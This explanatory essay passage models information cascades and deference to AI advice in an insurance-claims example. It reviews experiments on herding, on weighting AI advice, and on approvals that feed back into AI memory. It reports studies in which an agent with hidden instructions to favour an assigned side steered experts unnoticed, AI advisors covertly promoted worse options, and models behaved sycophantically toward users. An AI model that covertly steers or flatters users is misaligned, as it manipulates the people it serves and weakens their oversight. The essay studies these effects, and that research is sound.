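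|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 60.0% | 78.0% |
| 70% | 1.00 | 70.0% | 80.6% |
| 80% | 1.64 | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| 84.5% | 2.00 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 2.59 | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| 99% | 5.42 | 99.0% | 88.3% |

The two policies are equally good when the AI's accuracy is

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2},$$

or about 84.5 percent. These are the odds that two agreeing files would give. So individual approvers start to defer when the AI is worth one file, but deference doesn't improve the long-run result until the AI is worth two. Between 70 and 84.5 percent, each approver is right to defer and the office does worse because they all do.

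If approvers know how accurate the AI is, the office's accuracy matches the weak-evidence figure when the AI is up to 70 percent accurate and the deference figure above that. Upgrading the AI from 69 to 71 percent accuracy then lowers the office's long-run accuracy from about 80 to 71 percent, and the office doesn't recover until the AI reaches about 80 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the same effect for any public announcement that is slightly more accurate than a private signal, and call it the principle of countervailing adjustment. Better shared information leads people to set their own evidence aside sooner, which offsets some or all of the benefit.

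Whether an AI improves on having none depends on how approvers break ties. If they follow their own files when the evidence is balanced, the office without AI is right 84.5 percent of the time in the long run. Even an AI that approvers treat as weak evidence then makes late decisions worse unless its accuracy exceeds 84.5 percent. Its recommendation tips the balance in cases that would otherwise have stayed open, so fewer files influence the record before a cascade begins. The average is 1.6 files when the AI is right and 2.2 when it is wrong, compared with 3.4 without it. If approvers break ties by tossing a coin instead, the office without AI is right only 75.3 percent of the time, and an AI treated as weak evidence improves on that.

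Errors that repeat the AI's mistake may also be more expensive than other errors. An insurer that uses one assistant in every branch would make the same mistake everywhere, whereas mistakes by local approvers would differ. Lu and colleagues let a failure to correct the AI cost κ times as much as the loss of a correct recommendation. Deference raises preservation by $(1-q)^2/(1-q+q^2)$ and lowers correction by $q^2/(1-q+q^2)$, so it is worthwhile only if the AI's accuracy exceeds

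$$\frac{\kappa q^2}{(1-q)^2+\kappa q^2}.$$

At q = 0.7 this is 84.5 percent for κ = 1, about 92 percent for κ = 2, and about 98 percent for κ = 10.

### What an outsider sees

Suppose an auditor finds fourteen approvals on the dishwasher claims and treats each as an independent judgment that is right 70 percent of the time. She multiplies the odds by 2.33 for each one and concludes that the odds are about 142,000 to 1 that the valve is to blame. If all fourteen approvers deferred to an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the correct odds are 4 to 1, because the AI's recommendation is the only evidence behind the approvals.

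Each further approval raises the auditor's log-odds by 0.85 but provides no new evidence. Lu and colleagues show that after N approvals her excess confidence is $N L_q - L_\alpha$, which grows without limit. Below the threshold, a few files reach the record before the cascade starts, but the total evidence is still limited. If the AI is 60 percent accurate, a cascade that agrees with it never justifies odds above 3.5 to 1, however long it runs.

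The auditor would make much the same mistake with an ordinary cascade, and her confidence would grow at the same rate. But an ordinary cascade rests on two more files for one side than for the other, which justifies odds of 5.4 to 1. When every reviewer defers to the AI, the reviewers add no evidence. If the auditor also adds the AI's recommendation as a separate reason to believe in the valve, she counts it yet again.

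The likelihood ratios that an office measures with seeded errors have the same limitation. If each approval has a ratio of 2.33, fourteen approvals combine to 2.33 to the fourteenth power only when the approvers err independently. When they all rely on the same recommendation, an error that gets past one is likely to get past the others.

A count can also understate the AI's influence. Lu and colleagues simulated sequences of 50 people in which the AI label appeared only partway through. A strong AI redirected everyone who came after its label, but if the label appeared in the second half, the majority of all recorded decisions still reflected the earlier herd.

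### When nobody knows who used the AI

A careful auditor can discount the fourteen approvals if she knows that everyone saw the recommendation. In many offices she would not know, because only some handlers consult an AI and the decisions look alike. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, models this situation. Each person is an AI user with probability λ. All AI users receive the same signal and have no other private evidence. Everyone else receives an independent signal. Everyone knows λ and sees the earlier choices, but nobody sees which ones came from AI users.

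Shared AI use has two opposite effects here. It makes long runs of agreement more common, which Wang calls echo-herding. Rational observers know this and give such runs less weight, which Wang calls the echo-discount. Suppose that half the handlers use the AI, that the AI and the files are both 70 percent accurate, and that the first two handlers each follow their own signal. There is a one in four chance that both used the AI. Two payments in a row then have a probability of

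$$0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0.49 = 0.54$$

if the valve is to blame, and 0.14 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3.8, compared with 5.4 for two independent files and 2.3 for one. An observer should therefore count the two payments as about 1.6 files.

AI users can interpret the record better than anyone else because they know what the AI recommended. Suppose the first handler pays, and the second is an AI user whose AI recommends holding. She can infer that the first handler had a file, since an AI user would have held. If files are more reliable than the AI, she pays too. The AI's recommendation then stays hidden, and her payment lengthens the run without adding evidence.

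For an AI less accurate than the files, which effect is larger again depends on the tie rule. If people with balanced evidence follow their own signal, any share of AI users raises the risk of a wrong cascade. If they toss a coin, a share above one half raises the risk, but a small share lowers it. With a small share, the first payment is slightly weaker evidence than a file because it might have been based on the AI's recommendation. A second handler whose file disagrees therefore follows the file instead of tossing a coin, so the record reflects more private evidence.

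If the AI is more accurate than the files, independent handlers follow the first decision at once. An AI user whose recommendation contradicts the run will still break it, however long it has become. No independent handler would do this, so everyone can infer the AI's recommendation from that one dissenting decision. They can also infer that the first decision came from a file. If the AI's recommendation is stronger evidence than two files combined, it outweighs both that file and the next handler's, and later handlers all follow it. The risk of a wrong cascade then equals the AI's own error rate, whatever share of handlers use it. When files are 70 percent accurate, the AI must again be more than 84.5 percent accurate to outweigh two of them.

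When the AI's accuracy is between 70 and 84.5 percent, its recommendation is revealed, but later files can still overturn it. A cascade starts when one side leads the other by a required number of decisions. Because that lead must be a whole number, a tiny improvement in the AI can change it by one and suddenly make the AI's mistakes harder to reverse. In Wang's example, where 10 percent of people use the AI, the risk of a wrong cascade jumps twice, by about 3 and 4 percentage points. After each jump, the AI's accuracy has to rise by 4 or 5 points to bring the risk back down.

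The echo-discount relies on people knowing how common AI use is. *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* (Chen, 2026) studies people who are unsure how good others' information is and pick the option with the best worst case. With enough of this uncertainty, cascades form almost surely, whatever the quality of the signals. Chen's model is not about AI, but handlers who can only guess how many colleagues consulted a chatbot are in a similar position. Their uncertainty may not make them rely more on their own files, although Wang's model suggests it would.

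### Whether approvers should defer

An approver could object that deferring to the AI is sensible if it is right more often than she is. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes the philosophical version of this objection, known as the track-record argument. It holds that when an authority reliably outperforms someone, that person will be right most often by adopting its verdicts in place of their own reasons, because any compromise lets their own errors back in. Lange calls this position AI Preemptionism and rejects it. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which people should treat the AI's output as a reason to weigh together with their own.

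If an approver's file is right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right 80 percent of the time, she will approve the AI's recommendation whether or not the file supports it. When the two disagree, weighing them leaves a 63 percent chance that the AI is right, so she still approves. The disagreement lowers her confidence from 80 to 63 percent, but nobody can tell that from her approval.

For a single decision, the objection is correct if the approver only wants to be right, but it can fail if she has other motives. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, study a decision maker who gains from outdoing the AI or from sharing the blame with it. Suppose seals cause 60 percent of the leaks and the handler's own reading is right 80 percent of the time. A correct decision earns her one point, a mistake shared with the AI loses one, and a mistake made alone loses three. In their model,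 if the AI is slightly less than 75 percent accurate, she combines its advice with her own reading and is right about 81 percent of the time. If the AI is slightly more than 75 percent accurate, she copies it every time and is right only 75 percent of the time. Without the extra loss for lone mistakes, her accuracy doesn't drop.

Even when deferring to the AI is best for the current decision, it can be bad for the people who decide later. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an information externality, because early deciders have no reason to consider how revealing their signals would help later ones. Suppose the approvers all agree to treat the AI, which is right 80 percent of the time, as weak evidence. The first approver is then right 70 percent of the time instead of 80, the second about 83 percent, and everyone after that at least 80 percent. The later gains outweigh the first approver's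 loss once six people have decided. However, the first claimant faces a higher chance of a wrong decision, and an insurer might find it hard to justify a decision that its own employee thought was probably wrong.

The objection holds outright if nobody will use the approval as evidence, or if only a few related decisions will follow. It also holds in the long run if the AI's recommendation is stronger evidence than two files and its errors do no more harm than other errors. Refusing to defer then becomes increasingly wasteful. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the error rate is 1 percent when reviewers defer to it and almost 12 percent when they treat it as weak evidence.

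The value of the approver's opinion also depends on whether she knows anything that the AI doesn't. In the model, her file is independent evidence. If the assistant has already read the same photographs and plumber's note, and reads them better than she does, her opinion adds little to the record, so little is lost when she defers. But she may have a laboratory report that the AI never saw. If the report is 95 percent reliable and contradicts an AI that is 80 percent reliable, there is about an 83 percent chance that the AI is wrong, and she should reject its recommendation. Lange likewise advises people not to defer when they have evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider, when the question is outside the AI's validated domain, when the AI shows signs of bias or recurring error, or when a comparably reliable source disagrees. Lange also warns that a strong track record can lead users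 to assume that the AI has already taken their reasons into account.

The track-record argument depends on how often the AI has been right, which approvals cannot be used to measure if approvers defer. If an AI is right 80 percent of the time, independent approvers whose files point to the right answer 70 percent of the time would agree with it only 62 percent of the time. Approvers who defer would agree with it every time, and would do the same with an AI that was right 55 percent of the time. An insurer that wants to know whether its staff are right to defer has to compare the recommendations with something else, such as laboratory findings on the valves and seals.

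## How people act in experiments with earlier choices and AI advice

The calculations so far mostly assume that people weigh evidence correctly, so Carol ignores her own file when the record outweighs it, and approvers defer to any AI that is more reliable than they are. In experiments, people who see only other people's choices stick with their own evidence longer than this assumption predicts. Responses to AI advice vary much more, and seem to depend on whether people had already formed a view before receiving it.

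### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, built a physical version of the basic model. A die roll chose one of two urns. One held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other held the reverse. Six people took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and guess which urn it came from. A single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, and everyone could work this out. Each person knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws, and earned $2 for a correct guess.

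Cascades formed in roughly 70 percent of the rounds in which the draws made one possible. In these cascades, people ignored their own ball when it contradicted the earlier guesses, and some groups settled on the wrong urn. But many participants followed their own ball even when the earlier guesses outweighed it, and groups of six were too small to show how such people would affect a long sequence of guesses.

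In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey, Rogers and colleagues (2007) used sequences of 20 or 40 people whose private signals were right either five-ninths or two-thirds of the time. In the basic model, nearly every sequence of that length ends in a cascade that never breaks, but in the experiment cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, often several times in one sequence. When a collapse led to a cascade on the opposite choice, the switch was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

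The insurance office example illustrates why wrong runs tend to collapse sooner than right ones. Suppose that after a run of payments, a handler whose file points to the seal goes against the run 30 percent of the time, and one whose file points to the valve never does. If the run is wrong, 70 percent of files point to the seal, so each new handler has a 21 percent chance of breaking the run. If the run is right, 30 percent of files point to the seal, and the chance is 9 percent. On average, a wrong run therefore lasts about five more handlers and a right one about eleven.

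A long run is also more informative in such an office, because each further payment adds some evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.91/0.79, or about 1.15, whereas Carol's payment had a ratio of exactly 1 and added none. A ratio of 1.15 is about a sixth of the evidence in one file, and almost the same as one approval from an average tester in the Claude Code study. A handler who breaks the run reveals the full evidence in her file, because only an opposing file could have made her do it.

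Goeree and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people make mistakes, more often when the loss from a mistake is small, and take into account that others do the same. They also found that people gave too little weight to earlier choices compared with their own signal.

Weizsäcker (2010) measured that tendency across 13 experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* Participants might ignore earlier choices because they suspect the others were careless, so Weizsäcker used the data to estimate which choice would have paid best given how people actually behaved. In situations where it paid to follow others against one's own signal, participants earned 53 percent of the possible payoff, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should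 have been enough.

### Why holding on to one's own evidence helps others

This is a mistake for the person deciding. Suppose the files are only 60 percent reliable and Ann and Bob have both paid. Carol's file points to the seal, but the odds still favour paying by 1.5 to 1. If she insists on odds of 2 to 1 before paying, she holds, and she is right 40 percent of the time instead of 60. But her decision now reveals what her file showed, and Dan can use that information.

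If every handler follows the 2 to 1 rule and everyone knows it, a cascade needs a larger lead to start, unless the files are already quite reliable.

| File accuracy | Lead that starts a cascade, correct weighing | Lead under the 2 to 1 rule | Wrong cascades, correct weighing | Wrong cascades under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.6% | 2 | 5 | 39.0% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 30.8% | 22.9% |
| 66.7% | 2 | 3 | 20.0% | 11.1% |
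| 70% | 2 | 2 | 15.5% | 15.5% |

At 70 percent the rule changes nothing, because an opposing file after two payments still leaves odds of 2.33 to 1. If handlers were slightly more stubborn and demanded odds of 3 to 1, they would need a lead of three and would be wrong only 7.3 percent of the time.

People might be just as stubborn with an AI. With files at 70 percent, an approver who insists on odds of 2 to 1 before deferring would defer only to an AI that is more than about 82 percent accurate. That is close to the 84.5 percent at which deference starts to improve the office's long-run accuracy, so a bias that hurts the individual would put her near the policy that suits the group. It would also work against the fear of blame, which can make an approver demand odds of 2 to 1 before rejecting the AI's advice. But Weizsäcker's data come from people watching other people, and people may not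 treat an AI the same way.

### How much weight people give an AI's verdict

Lu and colleagues estimated this from an existing experiment in which 538 people judged whether news stories were real or fake, with about ten judgments each. The experiment had 480 sequences, and in each one 11 people judged the same story in turn. Each person gave a first judgment, saw what earlier people had decided, then gave a final judgment that went on the record. A third of the sequences had no AI. In the rest, participants saw an AI's verdict either before or after their first judgment.

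The AI was right 75 percent of the time. People's own impressions, which the original researchers had measured in a pilot study, were right about 51.5 percent of the time. On the log-odds scale, the AI's verdict has a weight of 1.10 and an impression has a weight of about 0.06, so one verdict should count as much as about 18 impressions. Participants who knew these figures and weighed them correctly would have copied the AI every time.

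Sequences in which all 11 people agreed with the AI were rare. To measure how people weighed the evidence, Lu and colleagues fitted a model in which each person's choice depends on their own first impression, the AI's verdict and the tally of earlier judgments, and estimated the weight of each from the data. The average person gave the AI's verdict 0.49 times the weight of their own impression (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67).

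The strict model failed because it used the true accuracies rather than the accuracies people believed, which are what they act on. If participants had correctly put the AI's accuracy at 75 percent, a weight of 0.49 would mean they thought their own impressions were right about 90 percent of the time. If they had instead known how poor their impressions were, the same weight would mean they thought the AI was right less than 51 percent of the time. The data cannot separate overconfidence from distrust of the AI because they determine only the ratio between the two weights.

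The AI still had a strong effect. When it was wrong, the consensus was right well under half the time in sequences where people saw its verdict, compared with about 54 percent in sequences without an AI. One AI verdict influenced people about as much as 3.5 earlier human judgments, and more if they saw it before forming an impression. Together, the two ratios imply that an earlier human judgment counted for only about a seventh as much as a person's own impression. That fits Weizsäcker's finding that people discount what others have chosen.

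These weights delay a cascade but do not prevent one. The AI's verdict alone does not outweigh the average person's impression, but the verdict plus a lead of four earlier judgments does. An approver in the insurance office who used the same weights would still rely on her own file for the first few dishwasher claims. After four straight approvals, she would be more likely than not to approve a claim that she would have held based on her file alone.

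Participants varied widely around the average. About 46 percent gave their own impression much more weight than the AI. About 20 percent gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, enough to follow it from the start. The model could not clearly assign the remaining 34 percent to either group. Lu and colleagues found no group like the 20 percent in the sequences without AI, where nobody seemed ready to give up their own impression for a single earlier judgment.

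A minority who give the AI too much weight can greatly reduce how many of its mistakes a crowd corrects. Lu and colleagues simulated a crowd in which 60 percent of people gave the AI 0.4 times its proper weight and 40 percent gave it 2.5 times. When the files were 70 percent accurate and the AI was 85 percent accurate, the crowd corrected only 19 percent of the AI's mistakes. If everyone had treated the AI as weak evidence, the crowd would have corrected 62 percent.

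In many cases, giving the AI too little weight also does less harm than giving it too much. With the same files, deferring to an AI that is actually 55 percent accurate lowers the office's long-run accuracy by about 22 points, while treating one that is actually 95 percent accurate as weak evidence lowers it by about 8.

The estimates come from one experiment with 40 news stories. People may also have had the same misconceptions about particular stories. Some sequences of choices went against the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which is hard to explain if people's impressions were independent. A person with a laboratory report on a valve also has more reason to trust her own evidence than someone guessing whether a headline is true.

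Professionals discount AI advice too. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with radiologists and an AI tool that performed better than two-thirds of them. The doctors often overrode the tool's confident predictions, and access to it did not raise their average performance.

Agreement with an AI can make people more confident in their own judgment even when they don't change their answer. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. Participants gave their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's probability and could revise. In a training phase, the researchers arranged for the algorithm to agree with each person on nine, five or one of ten hard cases, while keeping its apparent accuracy the same. This made little difference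 to how often people followed it afterwards. Those who had seen more agreement became more confident in their own predictions, but only if they hadn't been told how the training cases turned out. Many approvers don't learn how their cases turn out either. A handler who never hears what the laboratory found could take fourteen agreements with the assistant as a sign that she is good at dishwasher claims.

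### The trial with professional analysts

In all these experiments, the advice was only a verdict or a number. An AI agent that works alongside a person can also explain, argue and answer objections. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) presents a randomised trial of this kind of advice. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin give the full results in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*.

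Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, each spent about an hour with Claude Code on an analysis for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had been offering its members an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or close it. The board would extend it if the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent.

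*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for four choices the analysts had to make. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare farms by the change after enrolment or by adjusted levels. They could estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership, and weight farms equally or by production. A competent analyst could defend either option for each choice. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold.

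For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour at each choice, and another decided which way it would lean on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose their agent's side 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the coin assigned it to her agent than when the coin assigned the alternative.

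| What the agent's lean affected | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation to extend or close the service | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

Some of the 86 percent must come from people who had no opinion of their own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position on 77 percent of the decisions. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when an analyst had taken a position and the agent disagreed, 60 percent switched. The 53-point effect of the agent's disagreement implies that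 only about 7 percent switched when it agreed, so analysts changing their minds on their own explains little of the switching.

The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, and with 50 people the trial could not distinguish it from chance. This offers limited reassurance, because the analyst's choices of measure, method, population and weighting determine which side of the board's threshold the estimate falls on, and the recommendation mostly follows from that. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or close from the randomly assigned leans alone, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation.

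### What the analysts wrote and remembered

Afterwards the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody guessed that the agent had been assigned a side. Those who had followed it on every choice were as confident as the other analysts.

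Analysts who repeated the agent's argument may still have thought about it and accepted it because it was good. But there were equally good reasons for the other option, and the agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose it. A coin flip had decided which option the agent favored, so its preference was not evidence about which was better, even if its arguments were sensible.

People, like AI systems, can fail to mention what influenced their judgment. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on house listings and had estate agents and students value the properties. The altered prices shifted both groups' valuations by about the same amount. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and cited the features of the house and their professional judgment.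 An experienced handler could therefore write a rationale that omits the AI assistant's influence without intending to mislead.

Experience did not reliably protect people in the Anthropic trial either. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that work experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, though with 50 participants the trial could have missed a moderate one. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) had 20 professionals think aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's work. Expertise may help people notice an invalid answer but help less when both answers are valid, though a study of 20 people is too small to settle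 this.

### Better work and less variety

The trial also gives a reason to use the agent. According to IT之家, 6 percent of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. The group without AI had only 11 people, so 55 percent means six of them. 新智元 says these 11 chose to work without AI. If so, people were not randomly assigned to the groups, and some of the gap could reflect differences between them. The gap is still large, and the trial gives little reason to think analysts should work alone.

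An agent can remove coding errors, which a reviewer can check, while still influencing choices that no check would mark as wrong. An office that judged its assistant only by error rates would notice only the improvement.

The outcome across many analysts depends on whether their agents lean the same way. In the trial, coin flips varied which side the agent favored, but ordinary agents have leans of their own. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. A given set of five would come up by chance in about 3 percent of runs.

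Suppose two analysts work separately, each follows their own agent 86 percent of the time, and both agents lean the same way. The analysts will agree on any one choice about 76 percent of the time, and on all four about a third of the time. If a separate coin flip decided each agent's lean, these figures would be 50 percent and 6 percent. A manager who took matching reports as confirmation would repeat the auditor's mistake with the fourteen approvals. The calculation assumes that an ordinary agent is as persuasive as one instructed to argue, which the trial did not test.

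### Why the two kinds of experiment differ

Readers of news stories gave an AI half the weight of their own impression, while trained analysts went along with one 86 percent of the time. The first number measures how much weight people give advice, and the second measures how often they follow it. A person with no impression of her own will follow even advice to which she gives little weight, because she has nothing to weigh against it. Every participant in the news experiment recorded a judgment before the final one, whereas the agent in the analysts' trial often spoke to someone who had not yet thought about the question.

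A fairer comparison is with the 60 percent of analysts who switched after taking a side. Under the weights that Lu and colleagues estimated, the average person would keep their own view more often than not when only the AI disagreed. There is still a gap between the two results, but it is much smaller than it is with the 86 percent figure.

Arguments probably account for part of it. A person given only a verdict can judge it only by how much she trusts the source, but an argument can persuade someone who has little trust in AI. Arguments can also sway people when one answer is better than the others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, with an AI advisor. The researchers designed one option in each decision to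 be best. Advisors with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 79 to 87 percent of participants still called these advisors helpful.

But arguments can't be the whole explanation, because people in the University of Washington's hiring experiment followed most of a severely biased AI's picks with little or no debate.

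The kind of question also matters. A news story is either true or false, and a reader may feel that she knows which. There is no right answer in the same sense about whether to weight farms by size, so an analyst who gives way has not made a mistake and has less reason to resist. Insurance work involves both kinds of question. A laboratory can establish that a seal wore out, but it cannot decide whether a valve weakened by years of limescale "burst" within the meaning of the policy.

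The trial's method would work for the limescale question, where seeded errors would not because they need a known right answer. An insurer could pick questions on which its own experts accept either reading, have the assistant argue for one at random, and count how often handlers adopt it. If handlers choose a given reading just as often when the assistant argues for the other one, their approvals reflect their own judgment, but if their choices change with the reading it argues for, the approvals mostly reflect the assistant.

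The setting also differed. A news reader makes one quick choice, while an analyst works with the agent for an hour, and each choice soon leads to code, charts and an estimate that she would have to redo if she changed her mind. Going along with the agent saves her effort at every step. No experiment has separated the effect of saving effort from the effects of argument and of having no settled view, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

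The trial's researchers told the agent to take a side, which may have made it more one-sided than usual. They tested only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. KIberblick notes that nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The 72-point effect is too large for these limits to explain away, but they make it risky to apply the figure to a claims handler with ten years' experience in water damage.

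### What happens when approvals feed back

Neither body of evidence covers a complete approval loop. In the news experiment, each judgment was passed on to later people but did not change the AI's verdict on the story. In the Anthropic trial, the agent responded to its analyst, but no analyst saw another's work and no approval influenced a later agent. Glickman and Sharot came closer by training an AI on people's judgments and then exposing other people to it.

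The long-run effect of the 86 percent depends heavily on the missing piece. Suppose the assistant must take a position on limescale and picks its first reading by a coin flip, and 86 percent of handlers adopt whichever reading it argues for. If it argues on each new claim for the reading that the previous handler approved, the coin flip shifts the first handler's chance of choosing a given reading by 72 percentage points, the fifth's by 19 and the tenth's by 4, so its influence soon fades. If it instead argues for whichever reading has more approvals on file, and returns to its original one when the count is level, the original reading becomes the permanent majority 86 percent of the time.

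## Approvals that return to the AI's context

An approval can change an assistant's later recommendations without retraining, because software builds a new context for each claim from the instructions, the claim file, the conversation so far and anything it retrieves from storage. The assistant can favour whichever interpretation of limescale has more approvals only if the software includes the approval counts in that context.

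Suppose a claims handler opens a dishwasher claim, the assistant recommends paying, and she clicks "approve". The click stays in the conversation, which the assistant rereads before each reply. When the session ends, memory software may summarize the exchange in a note, such as "staff treat leaks from this dishwasher as burst valves", and add it to later sessions. The claim also goes into a store of precedents, and a search tool retrieves it when a similar claim arrives. The approval count rises from fourteen to fifteen. If she also ticked "don't ask again", a settings file gains a rule that lets the next such claim proceed without her review.

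Each of these steps preserves less of the original evidence. The conversation still contains the plumber's note and the photographs, the memory note omits both, and the counter records only a number.

### Agreement within a conversation

A bare "yes" seems to have little effect on a model's answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked small open models short factual questions and varied the user's reply. When the model was wrong, replying "Yes, that's correct" or asking again almost never led it to a right answer. Stating the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as either. Stating a plausible wrong answer had a similar effect, turning many right answers into wrong ones.

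Tran also tracked 81 errors that one model had repeated when first asked the same question again. Asking further times fixed two of them, and a fresh conversation fixed none, while stating the right answer fixed between 75 and 95 percent. Since the errors also persisted in a fresh conversation, approval was probably not the reason they persisted. A handler who clicks "approve" leaves the assistant's mistake uncorrected, but typing an answer such as "it's the valve" may create a new mistake.

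Larger models also give way to users. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of five exchanges in which a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer. The models showed sycophancy, agreement or praise unsupported by the evidence, in 26 to 64 percent of 390 scenarios. Training can encourage this behavior. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's rate from 27 to 3 percent, but made most of the models less responsive to users' feelings. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause trouble, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

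In the insurance office, this can make one opinion look like two. Suppose the assistant, which is right 80 percent of the time, first recommends holding a claim. The handler's file, which is 70 percent reliable, points to a burst valve. She insists, the assistant changes its recommendation to "pay", and she approves. If the record keeps only the final recommendation, a later reader sees that the AI and a handler agreed and puts the chance of a burst valve at 90 percent. The correct figure is 37 percent, because the assistant originally recommended holding the claim.

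### What memory software keeps

Long-term memory carries such exchanges into later conversations where nobody is pressing the model. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as an inappropriate shift towards a user's stored beliefs when the question calls for a neutral answer. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared stored conversations in which the assistant had supported a user's misconception with ones in which it had objected. With a memory system called Zep, objecting lowered the later sycophancy rate from 24.8 to 15.7 percent on moral questions and from 8.5 to 3.6 percent on scientific ones. User retractions also had a strong corrective effect. A memory store that admits only approved recommendations therefore loses objections and retractions that can reduce later sycophancy.

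*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a message's claimed source changes how much a model relies on it, even when nothing in the transcript confirms the claim. The label "approved by claims staff" could therefore make a model rely more on a message, whether or not the staff had read the file.

### One recommendation counted six times

Suppose the assistant recommends paying and is right with probability 0.7. A handler approves without looking, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. The software stores the case, and the assistant finds it five times while handling later claims for the same dishwasher. Each time, it treats the stored approval as fresh evidence for the valve, as strong as the original recommendation. With the original, that makes six counts:

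$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^6 \approx 161.$$

The system's odds of 161 to 1 are a probability of 99.4 percent, which would mean about six wrong recommendations in a thousand. The chance that the recommendation is right is still 70 percent, because nobody has learned anything since the assistant made it, so about three hundred in a thousand would be wrong.

The inflated figure also makes the error harder to correct. Suppose a laboratory report that is 95 percent reliable now identifies the seal as the cause. If the evidence is weighed correctly, there is an 11 percent chance that the valve is at fault, so the insurer should hold.

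| Times the stored approval is counted again | Implied confidence in the valve | Actual accuracy | Decision after the laboratory report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70% | hold |
| 1 | 84.5% | 70% | hold |
| 2 | 92.7% | 70% | hold |
| 3 | 96.7% | 70% | pay |
| 4 | 98.6% | 70% | pay |
| 5 | 99.4% | 70% | pay |

Approvals are seldom pure copies, though. If the approvers glance at their files, their judgments share the AI's influence but also contain a little evidence of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula by Clemen and Winkler for this case. When errors are normally distributed and any two have correlation ρ, k sources are worth

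$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, fourteen approvals are worth about 1.6 independent judgments, and no number of approvals is worth more than 1.67. For yes-or-no reports that are right 65 percent of the time, Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6.

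Counting each source once is therefore exactly right only for copies. Shao and colleagues told models to follow this rule, in prompts that also stated how the reports depended on each other. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 test cases, and their answers moved away from the correct probability. Without the instruction, their answers had been almost exactly right. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

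Some models do treat copies as confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small open model, accepted 21 percent of the claims after one news report and 90 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. When all three reports came from the same outlet, it accepted 62 percent. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 50 percent, so phi4 was not simply multiplying odds as in the table. Approvals from fourteen different handlers resemble the reports from different outlets, which persuaded phi4 more often than those from a single outlet.

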